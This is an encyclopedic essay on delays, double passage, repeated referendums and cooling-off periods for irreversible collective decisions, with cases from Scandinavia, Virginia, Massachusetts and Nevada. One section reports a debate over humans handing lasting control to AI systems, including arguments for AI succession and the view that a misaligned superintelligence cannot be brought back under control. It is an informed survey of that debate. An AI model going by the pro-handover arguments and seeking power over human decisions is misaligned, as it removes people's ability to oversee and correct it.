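# Delays, repeated ratification and cooling-off periods for irreversible collective decisions

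## Irreversible decisions and the procedures that slow them down

Constitutions, statutes and treaties sometimes require a group to decide the same matter twice, wait before acting on a decision, or renew the decision on a fixed date. These staged procedures split one decision into several steps separated in time. They are used for choices that are hard to reverse, such as constitutional amendments, treaty withdrawals and secessions, and also for smaller matters such as doorstep sales and strikes.

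A decision is irreversible if its effects cannot be undone, or can be undone only at a cost nobody would pay. An execution is irreversible in the strict sense. If new evidence clears the prisoner a year later, a court can only quash the conviction and compensate the family. Sweden's switch from driving on the left to the right, in September 1967, is irreversible only because of the cost of switching back. The Swedish parliament could order drivers back to the left tomorrow, but the state would have to rebuild junctions, move signs and replace buses whose doors open on the right, for no apparent gain.

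The cost of reversing a decision usually grows with time. Sweden could have gone back far more cheaply after a few weeks than after ten years, so an early review could still have helped. An execution cannot be reversed at all, so every safeguard has to come before it. It also helps to identify which part of a decision is irreversible, since a parliament can repeal a death-penalty statute but cannot undo the executions carried out under it.

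### Majority rule and the next vote

Most groups decide most things by majority rule. The encyclopedia entry *Majority Rule* defines it, at its simplest, as a rule under which every member's vote counts equally and no minority can override a majority. Its defenders usually argue that it is efficient, that it is a way of reaching the objectively best decision, or that it respects political equality. *Five to Four* (2014), a law-review article about voting among judges, sets out these three arguments.

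Each of these arguments is easier to accept when another vote is coming. A mistake made in haste does less harm if it lasts only until the next parliament. A majority does not have to be right the first time if voters can see how a policy works and then drop it. People who lose today have an equal chance to win next time, as do people who are now too young to vote. That prospect is one plausible reason why losers obey, although Novak (2014) warns in *Majority Rule*, a survey of the research, that scholars have given too little attention to why minorities comply.

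A vote of 51 to 49 can raise a tax or fell an ancient forest. If two voters in a hundred change their minds the following year, a new vote can lower the tax again, but the forest will not grow back in the lifetime of anyone who voted. Felling it deprives the group of its means of learning from the mistake, the losing side of another chance to win the vote, and later generations of any say in the decision.

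Refusing or postponing a proposal can also be irreversible. If a council takes three years to decide whether to protect a bird's last breeding site, the bird may die out before the council decides.

### Four families of procedure

Under double passage, or approval by two legislatures, a parliament must adopt the same text twice, usually with a general election in between so that a newly elected parliament takes the second vote. Denmark, Norway and Sweden all amend their constitutions this way, as Albert (2016) notes in *Temporal Limitations in Constitutional Amendment*, which compares timing rules across many countries.

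A repeated referendum puts the same question to voters again. Nevada law requires this for constitutional amendments that citizens propose by petition, which must win at two successive general elections. Elsewhere, a government that has lost a referendum may call another, as Ireland's did after voters rejected the European Union's Treaty of Nice in 2001. Voters approved the treaty in 2002.

Waiting periods, or cooling-off periods, set a minimum time between a decision or dispute and the act that follows. South Korea's president must put a proposed constitutional amendment before the public for at least twenty days. In Italy each house of parliament must debate an amendment twice, at least three months apart. The Italian rule joins a waiting period to a second vote, a common combination.

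Sunset clauses, scheduled reviews and reversible stages apply after a decision is first approved. Under a sunset clause, a law or power expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A scheduled review only requires people to reconsider the decision. Canada's Constitution Act of 1982 required the prime minister to convene a constitutional conference within fifteen years. It took place in 1996, though Albert notes that some question whether it met the spirit of the requirement. With reversible stages, a group carries out a decision in parts and keeps the power to withdraw until the last part.

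Rules about time can limit delay as well as impose it. Albert separates deliberation floors, which set a minimum time for considering a proposal, from deliberation ceilings, which set a maximum. Australia has both, since a proposed amendment must go to the voters between two and six months after parliament passes it. The text of the United States Constitution contains neither, which allowed the states to finish ratifying the Twenty-Seventh Amendment in 1992, more than two hundred years after Congress sent it to them. Without a ceiling, ratification can take so long that no single generation ever agrees to the change.

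### Time, supermajorities and second chambers

Albert describes the rules for amending constitutions as devices that break up or concentrate power. The older and more familiar rules divide power among groups. Japan divides it among parties by requiring a supermajority (a share of the votes well above half) in the national legislature to pass an amendment. Bosnia and Herzegovina divides it among ethnic communities by requiring the assembly that amends the constitution to include Croats, Bosniacs and Serbs. Rules can also divide power across time, a dimension Albert thinks scholars have neglected.

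A supermajority rule raises the threshold for a single vote, while a time rule can leave the threshold unchanged and require that support last. Suppose that 55 per cent of legislators back a proposal this year and 55 per cent still back it in two years. A two-thirds threshold would block it for as long as opinion stayed the same, but two simple-majority votes would pass it. If 70 per cent back a proposal in the month after a terrorist attack and 45 per cent back it two years later, the two-thirds rule lets it through and the double vote stops it. The supermajority rule therefore protects a large minority even against a settled majority, while the double vote protects everybody against a majority that will not last.

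A second legislative chamber brings in other members, often chosen by other voters, so it may stop a proposal that favours one region or party. But if both chambers vote in the same week, their members have read the same news and feel the same alarm. Facts that nobody had at the first vote can emerge only if time passes before the second.

Constitutions often combine these devices. An Australian amendment needs an absolute majority in each house of parliament, followed by a waiting period and then a popular vote. Such combinations make it hard to isolate the effect of the wait. If a country with a long wait, a high threshold and two chambers rarely amends its constitution, any of the three could be the reason.

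### Reliability and legitimacy

One of two measures for judging a staged procedure is its reliability, meaning how seldom it gives the wrong answer. A procedure can approve a proposal that the group should have refused (a wrong approval) or refuse one that the group should have accepted (a wrong rejection). A rule that makes wrong approvals rarer will often make wrong rejections more common. Calling an answer wrong assumes some standard apart from the vote itself. That standard is clear enough for a bridge, but people may still disagree about a secession after fifty years. In that case, the most one can ask is whether voters would have chosen the same way with fuller information and more time to think.

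Legitimacy is how strong a claim a decision has to be accepted by the people it binds, including those who voted against it. Albert borrows a distinction between three kinds from the legal scholar Richard Fallon. Legal legitimacy comes from following the written rules. For amendments, sociological legitimacy comes from the approval of actors who represent disparate groups. Moral legitimacy rests on consent and cooperation rather than conquest.

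The Corwin Amendment, which Albert discusses, shows how far legal validity and moral authority can differ. The United States Congress passed it in March 1861, and it would have barred any later amendment from giving Congress the power to abolish slavery in the states. Three states ratified it before the Civil War interrupted the process. The proposal was legally in order, but the enslaved people it concerned most had no vote on it at any stage, and it is hard to see what moral claim it could have had on them.

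A second vote can also improve a decision's reliability without improving its legitimacy, or the reverse. Suppose that a government loses a referendum on a treaty, publishes an independent study that corrects several false claims from the campaign, and wins a second vote a year later. The second result is probably more reliable because the voters knew more. But many people on the side that won the first vote will suspect that the government would not have held a second if it had won the first, and they have a fair complaint. The opposite failure gets less attention. A parliament may hold its compulsory second vote after an election with the same parties, no new evidence and hardly any debate. Everyone accepts that the decision was properly made, but the second vote has caught no mistakes.

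### AI succession and handover

Giving artificial intelligence lasting control of humanity's future would be a decision without precedent. Handover means humans transferring lasting control over major decisions to AI systems. AI succession is a wider term for a future in which AI systems replace humans as the main holders of power or as the main inhabitants. A handover need not kill anyone. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports a hopeful version from San Francisco in which people live on as "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction they no longer choose. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, separates whether machines should govern people from whether they should do more of the work that people do now, and only governing counts as handover.

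Some people welcome the prospect of AI succeeding humanity. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for reinforcement learning (training AI systems through reward), as calling succession to AI "inevitable" and urging people not to resist it. The news site Vox defines "AI successionists" as those who see AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand over the world even if that meant human extinction. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes that definition and objects that the label obscures another camp, which wants humans to become digital beings and take over in that form.

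Others defend handing decisions to AI under certain conditions. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that future AI systems could be more virtuous, more intelligent and faster than human decision-makers, and that people should give them most high-stakes decisions. Bentham's Bulldog would do this only after the systems had proved themselves on smaller decisions and there was strong evidence that they were aligned (with no hidden aims that conflict with those their makers intended). Similarly, the essayist Scott Alexander, whom Teslo quotes, would let a godlike AI decide where it and humanity should go once people are convinced that it is aligned.

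The opponents include heads of the companies that build the most advanced systems. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported on 25 November 2026 that executives elsewhere were attacking a view they ascribed to the AI company Anthropic, that humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the charge the same day. In a reply reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it decides better or faster than democracy. Even if they were right, which he doubted, he thought society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He said this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". Sam Altman, who runs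 the rival company OpenAI, had written in May that it wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them, as Torres (2026) records in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*.

The two sides disagree because they judge decision-makers by different standards. Bentham's Bulldog finds it plausible that democratic participation matters only as a means to good decisions, and points out that nobody wants a popular vote on which cancer treatments to develop. On that view, a sufficiently reliable decision-maker needs no further claim to rule. On Amodei's view, no gain in reliability could make up for the lost legitimacy. Others dislike handover and still expect it. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that most AI companies know how unwelcome handover is and have nothing better to offer. The only alternative he knows of that is no worse is not to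 build superintelligent AI.

People disagree about whether a handover of power to AI could be reversed. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that places the irreversible step early, when someone switches on a superintelligent system with the wrong goals, because nobody can then regain control of it or change those goals. Bentham's Bulldog responds to the worry that handing over power is irreversible by arguing that humans in power have also locked in harmful institutions for very long periods.

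A handover of control to AI systems could come through a vote, a law or a treaty, or through small steps that nobody voted on. Dean Ball describes the second route in *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture that OpenAI published as his personal view. In his account, if human managers only slow a company down, competition gives its owners a reason to step aside, and the same pressure then works on the whole economy. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* treats the unvoted steps as already under way, since a legitimate process would have started by asking whether to build such systems at all. Bentham's Bulldog also expects a gradual handover, but one that still includes distinct choices, such as whether to give AI systems control over the legal system. A legislature could hold a second vote on such a choice, or require itself to wait before acting on the first vote.

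## Approval by two successive legislatures

Virginia's constitution requires double passage of amendments, followed by a referendum. A majority of all the members elected to each house must first agree to a proposed amendment. The General Assembly, the state legislature, votes again at its first regular session after the next general election of the House of Delegates, the lower house. If both houses agree again, the amendment goes to a referendum at least 90 days later.

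Voters can hold legislators to account for a pending amendment only if they know about it. From 1870 Virginia's constitution therefore required the state to publish a proposal three months before the election. The drafters of the 1971 constitution replaced that clause with the 90-day delay before the referendum because they were unsure what would count as publication. A separate statute still required court clerks to post each proposal at the courthouse door. Kelsey (2026) traces this history in *Scott v. McDougle*, an opinion of the Supreme Court of Virginia.

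The opinion also quotes a legislator named Slaughter, who explained in 1969 that the intervening election might let the General Assembly learn what people thought of the amendment, and that "upon reflection" members might decide to drop it. The delay can lead returning members to change their minds, but the election can also replace members who voted yes. If a legislature drops an amendment because another party has taken over, it has not necessarily learned anything about the amendment.

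Albert calls this arrangement the intervening elections model and classes it as a deliberation requirement, alongside deliberation floors and ceilings. He distinguishes these from safe harbours, periods when nobody may amend the constitution. Spain bars starting an amendment in wartime or during a state of emergency. Estonia makes reformers wait a year after a failed proposal before trying again on the same issue, and Greece allows no revision for five years after a successful one.

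Under the intervening elections model, the length of the wait depends on when in the term the first vote falls, whereas a minimum delay or a five-year safe harbour has a fixed length. A parliament that votes a month after an election may wait nearly four years for the next one, but one that votes in its last week waits hardly at all unless another rule sets a minimum.

### The Nordic rules

To amend the constitution, Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag, must take two decisions with identical wording, with a parliamentary election between them. The Riksdag's *Constitutional amendments pending decision* gives the purpose as allowing time for reflection and making sure that someone has thought the consequences through. The new Riksdag can only adopt or reject the pending text (Riksdag, 2026), so voters know which text the new members will vote on. However, correcting a drafting mistake found during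 the interval means restarting the process and waiting for another election. A third of the members can also demand a referendum, held together with the election.

Section 88 of the Danish constitution adds two requirements to approval by two successive parliaments. After the first vote, an election follows only if the government wishes to proceed, which in effect gives it a veto. If the new parliament passes the bill unchanged, voters decide in a referendum within six months. The yes votes must outnumber the no votes and amount to at least 40 per cent of the whole electorate.

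Norway fits Albert's model less neatly because the outgoing parliament does not vote on the proposal. Members submit it, and parliament publishes it, during the first three years of a four-year term. The next elected parliament can then adopt it by a two-thirds majority during its own first three years. These rules leave at least about a year between publication and the election, and they limit how long a proposal can stay open. But because a proposal needs no majority before the election, it can be pending without anyone knowing whether it has much support.

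Under section 73 of Finland's constitution, a proposed amendment that wins a simple majority in parliament waits until after the next parliamentary election. The new parliament can then adopt it, without material changes, by two-thirds of the votes cast. However, if five-sixths of those voting declare the proposal urgent, the sitting parliament can adopt it at once by two-thirds. Parliament did this in 2018 to loosen the constitutional protection of confidential communications, so that it could pass new intelligence laws before the election of April 2019.

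| Country | Before the election | After the election | Referendum | Faster route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Simple majority; from April 2027, at least half of all members | Simple majority; from April 2027, at least two-thirds of all members | If a third of members demand it | None for the fundamental laws |
| Denmark | Simple majority, and the government must wish to proceed | Simple majority | Always, with a 40 per cent threshold | None |
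| Norway | Submission and publication, no vote | Two-thirds | None | None |
| Finland | Simple majority | Two-thirds of votes cast | None | Five-sixths declare urgency, then two-thirds adopt |

The Finnish fast route lets five-sixths of those voting skip the wait, so any group of more than a sixth can insist on an election first. If all 200 members of parliament vote, 34 are enough. In ordinary times, this protects a small minority against a government in a hurry. The protection is weaker in the weeks after an attack or a financial crash, when five-sixths of a parliament are most likely to agree and a wait would be most useful.

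### Sweden's new threshold

On 4 November 2026, the Riksdag elected in September changed the rule on the second vote. The change itself went through double passage. According to the Riksdag's *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende (vilande grundlagsförslag)* (2026), at least half of all members will have to support an amendment at the first vote and at least two-thirds at the second. The new rule takes effect on 1 April 2027.

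*Political Consensus in the Balance* (Ruotsi, 2025) describes how a Swedish bill to strengthen the constitutional protection of democracy began with agreement across the parties and then divided the governing side. The Sweden Democrats, a nationalist party, recorded their dissent in committee before the second vote (Riksdag, *KU säger ja till grundlagsändringar om stärkt skydd för demokratin*, 2026). Opponents had earlier tried to force a referendum on the change, but their motion in the Riksdag won 70 of the 117 votes it needed.

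The new two-thirds threshold may change little in a normal year. A Social Democratic statement in the Riksdag cited the official inquiry's finding that two-thirds was already Swedish practice. The reform also met this threshold if *Sweden Locks In Democratic Safeguards* (Teige, 2026), a personal newsletter, is correct that the vote was 284 to 61, since two-thirds of the Riksdag's 349 members is 233.

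The new rule will matter when a narrow majority stops following the custom. Until April 2027, a bloc with 175 seats can pass an amendment, win the election by one seat and pass it again. After that, 117 members will be able to block the amendment at the second vote. The same number can now demand a referendum, but to block the amendment that way they have to persuade the public to reject it.

The reform also generally requires the first vote to take place at least four months before election day, which gives the parties and the press a summer to debate the text.

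### Two sessions in thirteen American states

The richest record of the effects of second votes comes from the United States, where Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, has tracked amendments through state legislatures. Nine states always require approval in two successive sessions. Four others (Connecticut, Hawaii, New Jersey and Pennsylvania) can require it, depending on the size of the first majority and other factors. In practice, all of these states except Hawaii and New Jersey also require an election between the sessions.

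Ballotpedia tracks whether amendments that passed one legislative session and needed approval in a second went on to pass again. It counts an amendment as a failure if the next legislature rejected it or never voted on it. Ballotpedia (2022) found that 60 of 91 such amendments had passed the second session since 2010, but 11 of the 14 that followed a change in party control had failed. By 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *Legislatively referred constitutional amendment, two-session requirements*, 85 of 132 had passed twice, and 17 of the 21 that followed a change in party control had failed (81 per cent). Where control stayed the same, the failure rate was 27 per cent, according to Ballotpedia's *When legislative party control changes, 81% of constitutional amendments failed*.

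The gap is wide, but Ballotpedia's list shows that the 21 amendments come from only seven changes of control, in Nevada, Pennsylvania, Virginia and Wisconsin, so they are not 21 separate tests. Six of the 17 failures came after Democrats won the Pennsylvania House in 2022.

In all 17 cases where amendments failed, at least one chamber never held a floor vote. In Virginia, both houses approved two amendments in 2021, one to remove the constitution's definition of marriage as between a man and a woman and one to restore voting rights to people who had served sentences for felonies. Republicans then won the House of Delegates. The Senate passed both amendments again, but a House subcommittee killed them by six votes to four, along party lines, so the full House never reconsidered them.

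Sometimes the two-legislature requirement only delayed an amendment. Nevada Democrats passed an amendment recognising marriage regardless of gender in 2013, but it failed when Republicans took over the legislature. Democrats won the legislature back, passed the amendment in 2017 and again in 2019, and voters approved it in 2020. In Pennsylvania, an amendment to allow lawsuits over past childhood sexual abuse had supporters in both parties but failed because Republicans wanted to pass it in one resolution with other amendments and Democrats wanted to pass it separately. For those who think the amendment was a good one, its failure was a wrong rejection.

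The four amendments that survived a change of control were less partisan. Two gave tax relief to veterans or their families, one set out rights for victims of crime, and one created a redistricting commission in Virginia. Each was approved by legislatures under different control, which is some evidence that its backing would last.

Still, 30 of the 47 failures were among the 111 amendments whose legislatures did not change control. Ballotpedia does not explain those 30. Some legislators may have reconsidered, while others may have lost interest, traded the amendment away, or voted yes the first time because they knew the vote was not final. A change of control is the clearest predictor of failure, but the other failures cannot all be assumed to be mistakes caught by reflection.

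Double passage may also discourage proposals. In an earlier count covering 2010 to 2018, Ballotpedia's *States requiring legislative approval of constitutional amendments over two sessions* reports an average of 0.5 amendments a year reaching the ballot in each two-session state, against 1.6 in each one-session state (1.3 without Alabama and Louisiana, which amend unusually often). Without the second vote, the two-session average would have been 0.7. The second vote therefore directly removed about 0.2 amendments a year, and the remaining gap of 0.6 or more arose earlier, perhaps because legislators don't start a process they expect to lose. But the two groups of states also differ in other ways, such as how detailed their constitutions are and how large a majority they require, so the averages don't show how much of that gap is due to double passage.

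The political scientist George Tsebelis defines veto players as actors whose agreement is needed for a change. In his theory, adding a veto player makes change harder only if its preferences differ from those of the others. By that reasoning, a second legislature with the same majority as the first is barely an obstacle, even though the constitution counts its approval as a separate step.

### Massachusetts changes its mind

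A proposed amendment to the Massachusetts constitution passed its first vote and failed its second, though the parties' strength in the legislature hardly changed in between. In November 2003 the state's highest court ruled that same-sex couples had a right to marry. On 29 March 2004 legislators, meeting jointly as a constitutional convention, voted 105 to 92 for the amendment, which would have limited marriage to a man and a woman and created civil unions for same-sex couples. The first same-sex weddings took place that May, and an election followed in November. On 14 September 2005 legislators rejected the amendment by 157 votes to 39.

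Democrats held both houses throughout, so most of the lost votes must have come from members who had voted yes eighteen months earlier. Brian Lees, the Republican leader in the Senate, had helped to write the amendment but now opposed it, arguing that same-sex marriage had begun and life had not changed for anyone except the couples who could marry. The vote is a clear example of legislators reconsidering a decision, but some opponents of same-sex marriage voted no for a different reason. They hoped for a stricter ban without civil unions, and campaigners had begun to collect signatures for one.

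Because the court had already made same-sex marriage lawful, legislators could see the results of the change they feared before they voted again. Most pending amendments have no effect until the last vote, so legislators hear arguments and forecasts while they wait but gain little experience of the change. This problem is worst for an amendment to allow an irreversible act, because nobody can try the act during the interval without giving up the protection that the second vote was meant to provide.

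### Virginia's election that had already begun

The amendment that created Virginia's redistricting commission was one of the few to survive a change of party control. Voters approved it in 2020 to take the drawing of congressional districts away from politicians. The commission deadlocked in 2021, and the state supreme court drew a map that gave one party six seats and the other five. On 31 October 2025 the General Assembly, under Democratic control, approved an amendment to let itself redraw the districts in mid-decade, in response to other states that were doing the same. It approved the amendment again in the session that began in January 2026. Both votes followed party lines. In February it enacted a new map, conditional on a referendum, under which one party could expect to win ten of the eleven seats.

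Voting in the intervening election ran from 19 September to 4 November 2025. By the day of the first legislative vote, Virginians had cast more than 1.3 million ballots, about 40 per cent of the final total. Those voters could no longer reward or punish a candidate for supporting the amendment. Everyone else had four days to learn what it contained and where their candidates stood.

On 27 January 2026 a trial judge in Tazewell County voided the vote, partly because early voting had already begun. The state's lawyers cited a 1912 precedent to argue that courts could not stop an amendment before voters had decided on it. The state supreme court let the referendum go ahead while the appeal continued (Levitt, *McDougle v. Nardo (also Scott v. McDougle)*, 2026). On 21 April the amendment won by 1,604,276 votes to 1,499,393, or 51.7 per cent. On 8 May the supreme court annulled the result by four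 votes to three (JURIST, *Virginia Supreme Court strikes down voter-approved partisan redistricting amendment*, 2026).

The case depended on the meaning of "general election". Writing for the majority, Kelsey defined it as the combined actions of voters casting ballots and officials receiving them and closing the polls on the last day. Under this definition, an election starts with the first early vote and ends on Election Day. Kelsey relied on dictionaries going back to 1735, which define an election as a choice or an act of choosing, and on colonial practice, in which sheriffs might spend days collecting votes from plantation to plantation.

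One clause of the constitution seemed to point to a single day, because it requires that delegates "shall be elected" on a Tuesday in November. Kelsey answered by comparing the election to a wedding, which can last for hours although the couple are not married until the officiant declares it. He also relied on the purpose of the intervening election, which even the state accepted is to let voters choose the house that will take the second vote. The General Assembly had put 63 amendments on the ballot since the 1971 constitution, and the state could name none whose first legislative vote came after voting in the intervening election had begun.

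Chief Justice Cleo Powell, writing for the three dissenters, argued that an election takes place on one day. A state statute defines a general election as one held on the Tuesday after the first Monday in November, and the General Assembly adopted that wording in 1970, while it was debating the new constitution. The early voting law places such voting in the 45 days "prior to" an election, which makes no sense if early voting is part of the election.

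Powell also applied the majority's definition to other clauses. The constitution bars courts from compelling voters to attend during an election. With a primary and a general election each year, courts under that definition could not compel voters to attend trials for about 90 days. A candidate must be 21 at the time of the election, and it would be unclear which of the 45 days counted. Federal courts had upheld early voting because the final choice happens on Election Day.

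Kelsey replied that a word can carry different senses in different clauses. That is true, but it makes the dictionary definitions he relied on less conclusive. Powell's reading is more consistent across the whole constitution but weaker in the clause at issue. If only Election Day counts, the General Assembly could hold its first vote on the Monday before it and claim on the Wednesday after that the people had been consulted. The state's lawyer accepted at the hearing that any first vote before Election Day would be enough.

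Yet the majority's reading would have allowed a first vote on 18 September, the day before the polls opened. Neither side could find a minimum period in the constitution, because the drafters had removed the three-month publication rule in 1971. The statute on courthouse notices still contained one, and the trial judge had also relied on it, but the majority did not decide whether breaking it invalidated the amendment. Sweden's new four-month rule prevents a first vote so close to an election.

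The timing of the court's decision damaged its legitimacy. More than three million people had voted by the time the judges ruled. In *Attorney General Jay Jones Statement Regarding Supreme Court of Virginia Decision*, the Virginia Attorney General's Office accused the court of silencing them and putting politics above the law. Kelsey answered that the state itself had insisted on waiting until after the referendum and could not then use the result as a shield. His argument is stronger on the law, but a voter who had queued to vote yes might reasonably feel that neither side had treated the ballot with much respect. On 15 May the US Supreme Court refused to suspend the ruling, and the 2021 map stayed in force for the November elections.

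### What voters decide in the intervening election

The majority's argument assumes that voters would have used the intervening election to judge the amendment. Kelsey cites John Dinan, a scholar of state constitutions, on the rule's historical purpose, which was to let people unseat legislators who had backed an unpopular amendment. Most states had such a rule in the nineteenth century, and many later dropped it to make amendment faster. This history shows that the rule gives voters an opportunity to judge an amendment, but not that many of them use it.

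There is good reason to doubt that voters weigh pending amendments when they choose legislators. Each voter has one vote to cover taxes, schools, hospitals and the candidates' character, as well as any pending amendment. A voter who turned against Virginia's Democrats in 2021 over one of these other issues also helped to stop the marriage amendment, perhaps without knowing that it was pending. Ballotpedia's figures on party control do not show whether voters considered the amendments carefully or had never heard of them.

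Sweden's 2026 election shows how little an election can reveal about support for a single proposal. Seven packages of constitutional amendments awaited a decision by the new Riksdag, on subjects from the parliamentary ombudsmen to wartime powers. One package combined a right to abortion with powers to restrict criminal organisations and to revoke the citizenship of some people with two nationalities. Edlund's *Rödgrön splittring om återkallande av medborgarskap* reports that the Left Party and the Greens largely supported the abortion clause but voted against the package because of the rest. Neither members of parliament nor their voters could vote on the parts separately.

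Voters also had little choice between the parties. The Social Democrats had opposed the citizenship clause but dropped their opposition in January 2026, citing gang crime, according to UA.News' *Swedish parliament to vote on changes to revoke citizenship*. This put them on the same side as the governing parties and the Sweden Democrats before the first vote, which took place on 20 May, according to Legit.ng's *Sweden Approves New Citizenship Rules Affecting People With Dual Nationality* (2026). The vote was less than four months before the election, so the new rule would ordinarily have barred it.

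Omni's *Riksdagen klubbar ändrad grundlag om medborgarskap* reports that the package passed its second vote in November by 292 to 51. The election had left the next government in doubt when Edlund wrote about the vote, but the amendment was quite safe because the large parties had already agreed on it. For a proposal like this, the intervening election works as a waiting period during which the campaign is about other things.

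Denmark avoids the problem by holding a separate referendum on the amendment after the second parliament approves it. However, in 1939 a new constitution failed even though about 92 per cent of those who voted supported it, because the yes votes came to roughly 44.5 per cent of the electorate and the rule then required 45. The next attempt, in 1953, cleared the same threshold by less than one percentage point.

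## Voting twice or more on the same question

A separate referendum, like the one Denmark holds on constitutional amendments, measures voters' opinion of one proposal on one day. Some places hold a second vote, as Nevada does with constitutional amendments proposed by citizens and Ireland did with the Treaty of Nice. In New Caledonia, a French territory in the south-west Pacific, a 1998 agreement allowed up to three votes on independence, and a yes majority in any of them would have ended the series.

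Nevada requires a second vote to confirm a yes but accepts a no at once. The Danish and Irish governments held second votes on European treaties after voters rejected them, and the New Caledonian agreement allowed further votes on independence after a no. In these cases, a single yes was enough. The difference matters a great deal when a yes cannot be undone.

### Nevada's two votes

Butterworth's *Do amendments to the Nevada Constitution have to be approved twice* describes two ways to amend the state's constitution. An amendment that starts in the legislature must pass two successive legislatures and then one popular vote. Citizens who collect enough signatures can bypass the legislature but must win two popular votes.

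Under the rule, which FindLaw reproduces, if a majority votes yes, the secretary of state publishes the proposal again and resubmits it at the next general election "in the same manner". A simple majority is enough both times, and nobody can change the wording in between. If a majority votes no at either election, the petition fails, but supporters can start again with new signatures.

Nevada voters adopted this rule in 1962, in a single vote, because the proposal came from the legislature. It was first applied in 1980. No other American state has a similar rule for amendments proposed by citizens, and voters in Florida (2020) and North Dakota (2020 and 2024) rejected similar rules, according to Ballotpedia's *Voters in Nevada must approve Question 6* (2024).

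Ballotpedia's *Two-election approval for ballot measures* records that 13 of 17 second votes up to 2024 confirmed the first. Both measures on the 2026 ballot also passed, bringing the total to 15 of 19. The yes share fell in 14 of the 17 earlier cases, by 8.7 points on average, though a few large drops account for much of that and the median change was a fall of 4.4 points.

Chance alone would produce some of this decline, but not a fall of 39 points. A petition reaches a second vote only after winning the first, so the list includes measures that were lucky in their first election and leaves out those that were unlucky.

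| Measure | First vote (yes) | Second vote (yes) | Votes cast on the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy choice | 72.4% (2016) | 33.0% (2018) | 1.08 million, then 0.96 million |
| Open primaries and ranked-choice voting | 52.9% (2022) | 47.0% (2024) | 0.99 million, then 1.41 million |
| Abortion rights | 64.4% (2024) | 63.5% (2026) | 1.41 million, then 1.06 million |
| Voter identification | 73.2% (2024) | 62.2% (2026) | 1.41 million, then 1.07 million |

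The 2026 figures come from 2 News' *U.S. Races*, with 98 per cent of precincts reporting. They could still change by a fraction of a percentage point. Clark County, which contains Las Vegas, certified its results on 13 November, and the state canvass was due on 24 November, according to The Las Vegas Focal's *Clark County Commission Unanimously Certifies 2026 General Election Results* (2026).

A large win in the first vote has been a poor predictor of the second result. Three of the four measures that voters rejected in the second vote had won more than 70 per cent in the first. If Nevada had held one vote with a two-thirds threshold instead of two votes, the same first-round results would have put those three measures into the constitution and defeated six that passed twice. Campaigners would have behaved differently under a different rule, but the figures fit the idea that a large majority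 may not last.

### Money, turnout and arguments between the votes

Energy choice would have ended the monopoly of the utility NV Energy and required the legislature to open the retail electricity market by 2023. Its supporters, chiefly the casino company Las Vegas Sands and the data-centre firm Switch, raised about $3.4 million for the 2016 vote, according to Ballotpedia's *Nevada Legislature to Minimize Regulations on the Energy Market*. NV Energy was neutral at first, as The Nevada Independent reported, and the committee that later led the opposition was not active in 2016. By 2018 supporters had raised $33.4 million and opponents $64 million, according to Ballotpedia's *Nevada Question 3, Changes to Energy Market*.

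The Nevada Independent attributed the reversal largely to a barrage of advertisements warning of higher bills, instability and risk. Voters also had other information. Governor Brian Sandoval set up a committee on the initiative in February 2017 (described on the Nevada Governor's Office of Energy's *EnergyChoice* page), and for two years politicians and companies had planned as if the measure would pass.

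Supporters could fairly complain that a monopoly had spent heavily to protect its position, and opponents could reply that voters had heard only one side in 2016. Nobody can say which vote was right, since Nevada never opened the market. But the 72 per cent majority in 2016 clearly did not reflect a settled judgment, and under a one-vote rule it would have amended the constitution.

Opponents also have a reason to save their money for the second vote. A businessman promoting a different amendment told The Nevada Independent's *Tracking 2026 Nevada ballot measures* (2026) that he expected little resistance that year, because opponents of measures that need a second vote sometimes wait until then to campaign. Where they do, the two votes are more like an unopposed election followed by a contested one than like two considered judgments. The first vote still filters out proposals that cannot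 win even unopposed, but a yes at that stage is weak evidence of considered support.

Lower turnout cannot explain the defeat of energy choice. About 120,000 fewer people voted on it in 2018 than in 2016. Even if all the missing voters had been supporters and everyone else had voted as before, it would still have won 69 per cent of the vote.

Higher turnout could explain why Nevada voters rejected ranked-choice voting in 2024 after approving it in 2022, even if nobody changed their mind. The measure would have let voters list candidates in order of preference. It also included open primaries, in which all voters choose among all candidates and the top five go forward. The main objection was already familiar in 2022, when the measure passed even though leading Democrats and Republicans attacked it as confusing, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevadans reject open primary, ranked-choice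 voting ballot measure* (2024). About 420,000 more people voted on the question in 2024. If everyone from 2022 had voted the same way again, the measure would have lost by the same margin if two-thirds of the additional voters said no.

Nevada holds general elections every two years and elects a president at every other one, so one of the two votes on a citizens' amendment falls in a presidential year and the other in a midterm year, when the electorate is usually smaller. The result has a wider base than if the same people voted twice, but a reversal at the second vote does not prove that voters reconsidered, because the change may come from who voted.

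Sondra Cosgrove of the group Vote Nevada, who supported the 2022 measure, told KUNR that the ranked-choice half was to blame for its defeat (*Sondra Cosgrove on why Question 3 failed*, 2024). She later petitioned for open primaries alone but did not collect enough signatures for the 2026 ballot. Because the wording was fixed, voters had to accept or reject both reforms together in each vote.

In 1994 Nevada voters approved term limits for state and local officials, including judges, with 70 per cent of the vote. The Nevada Supreme Court then ordered the state to split the measure into separate questions on politicians and judges for its second vote, reasoning that voters who liked term limits in general might not have distinguished between branches of government. In 1996 the limits for politicians passed with 54 per cent, and the limits for judges failed with 41 per cent. A companion measure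 on members of Congress never reached a second vote because the US Supreme Court had ruled such limits unconstitutional. In both cases the interval between votes gave courts time to deal with a defect that voters had missed.

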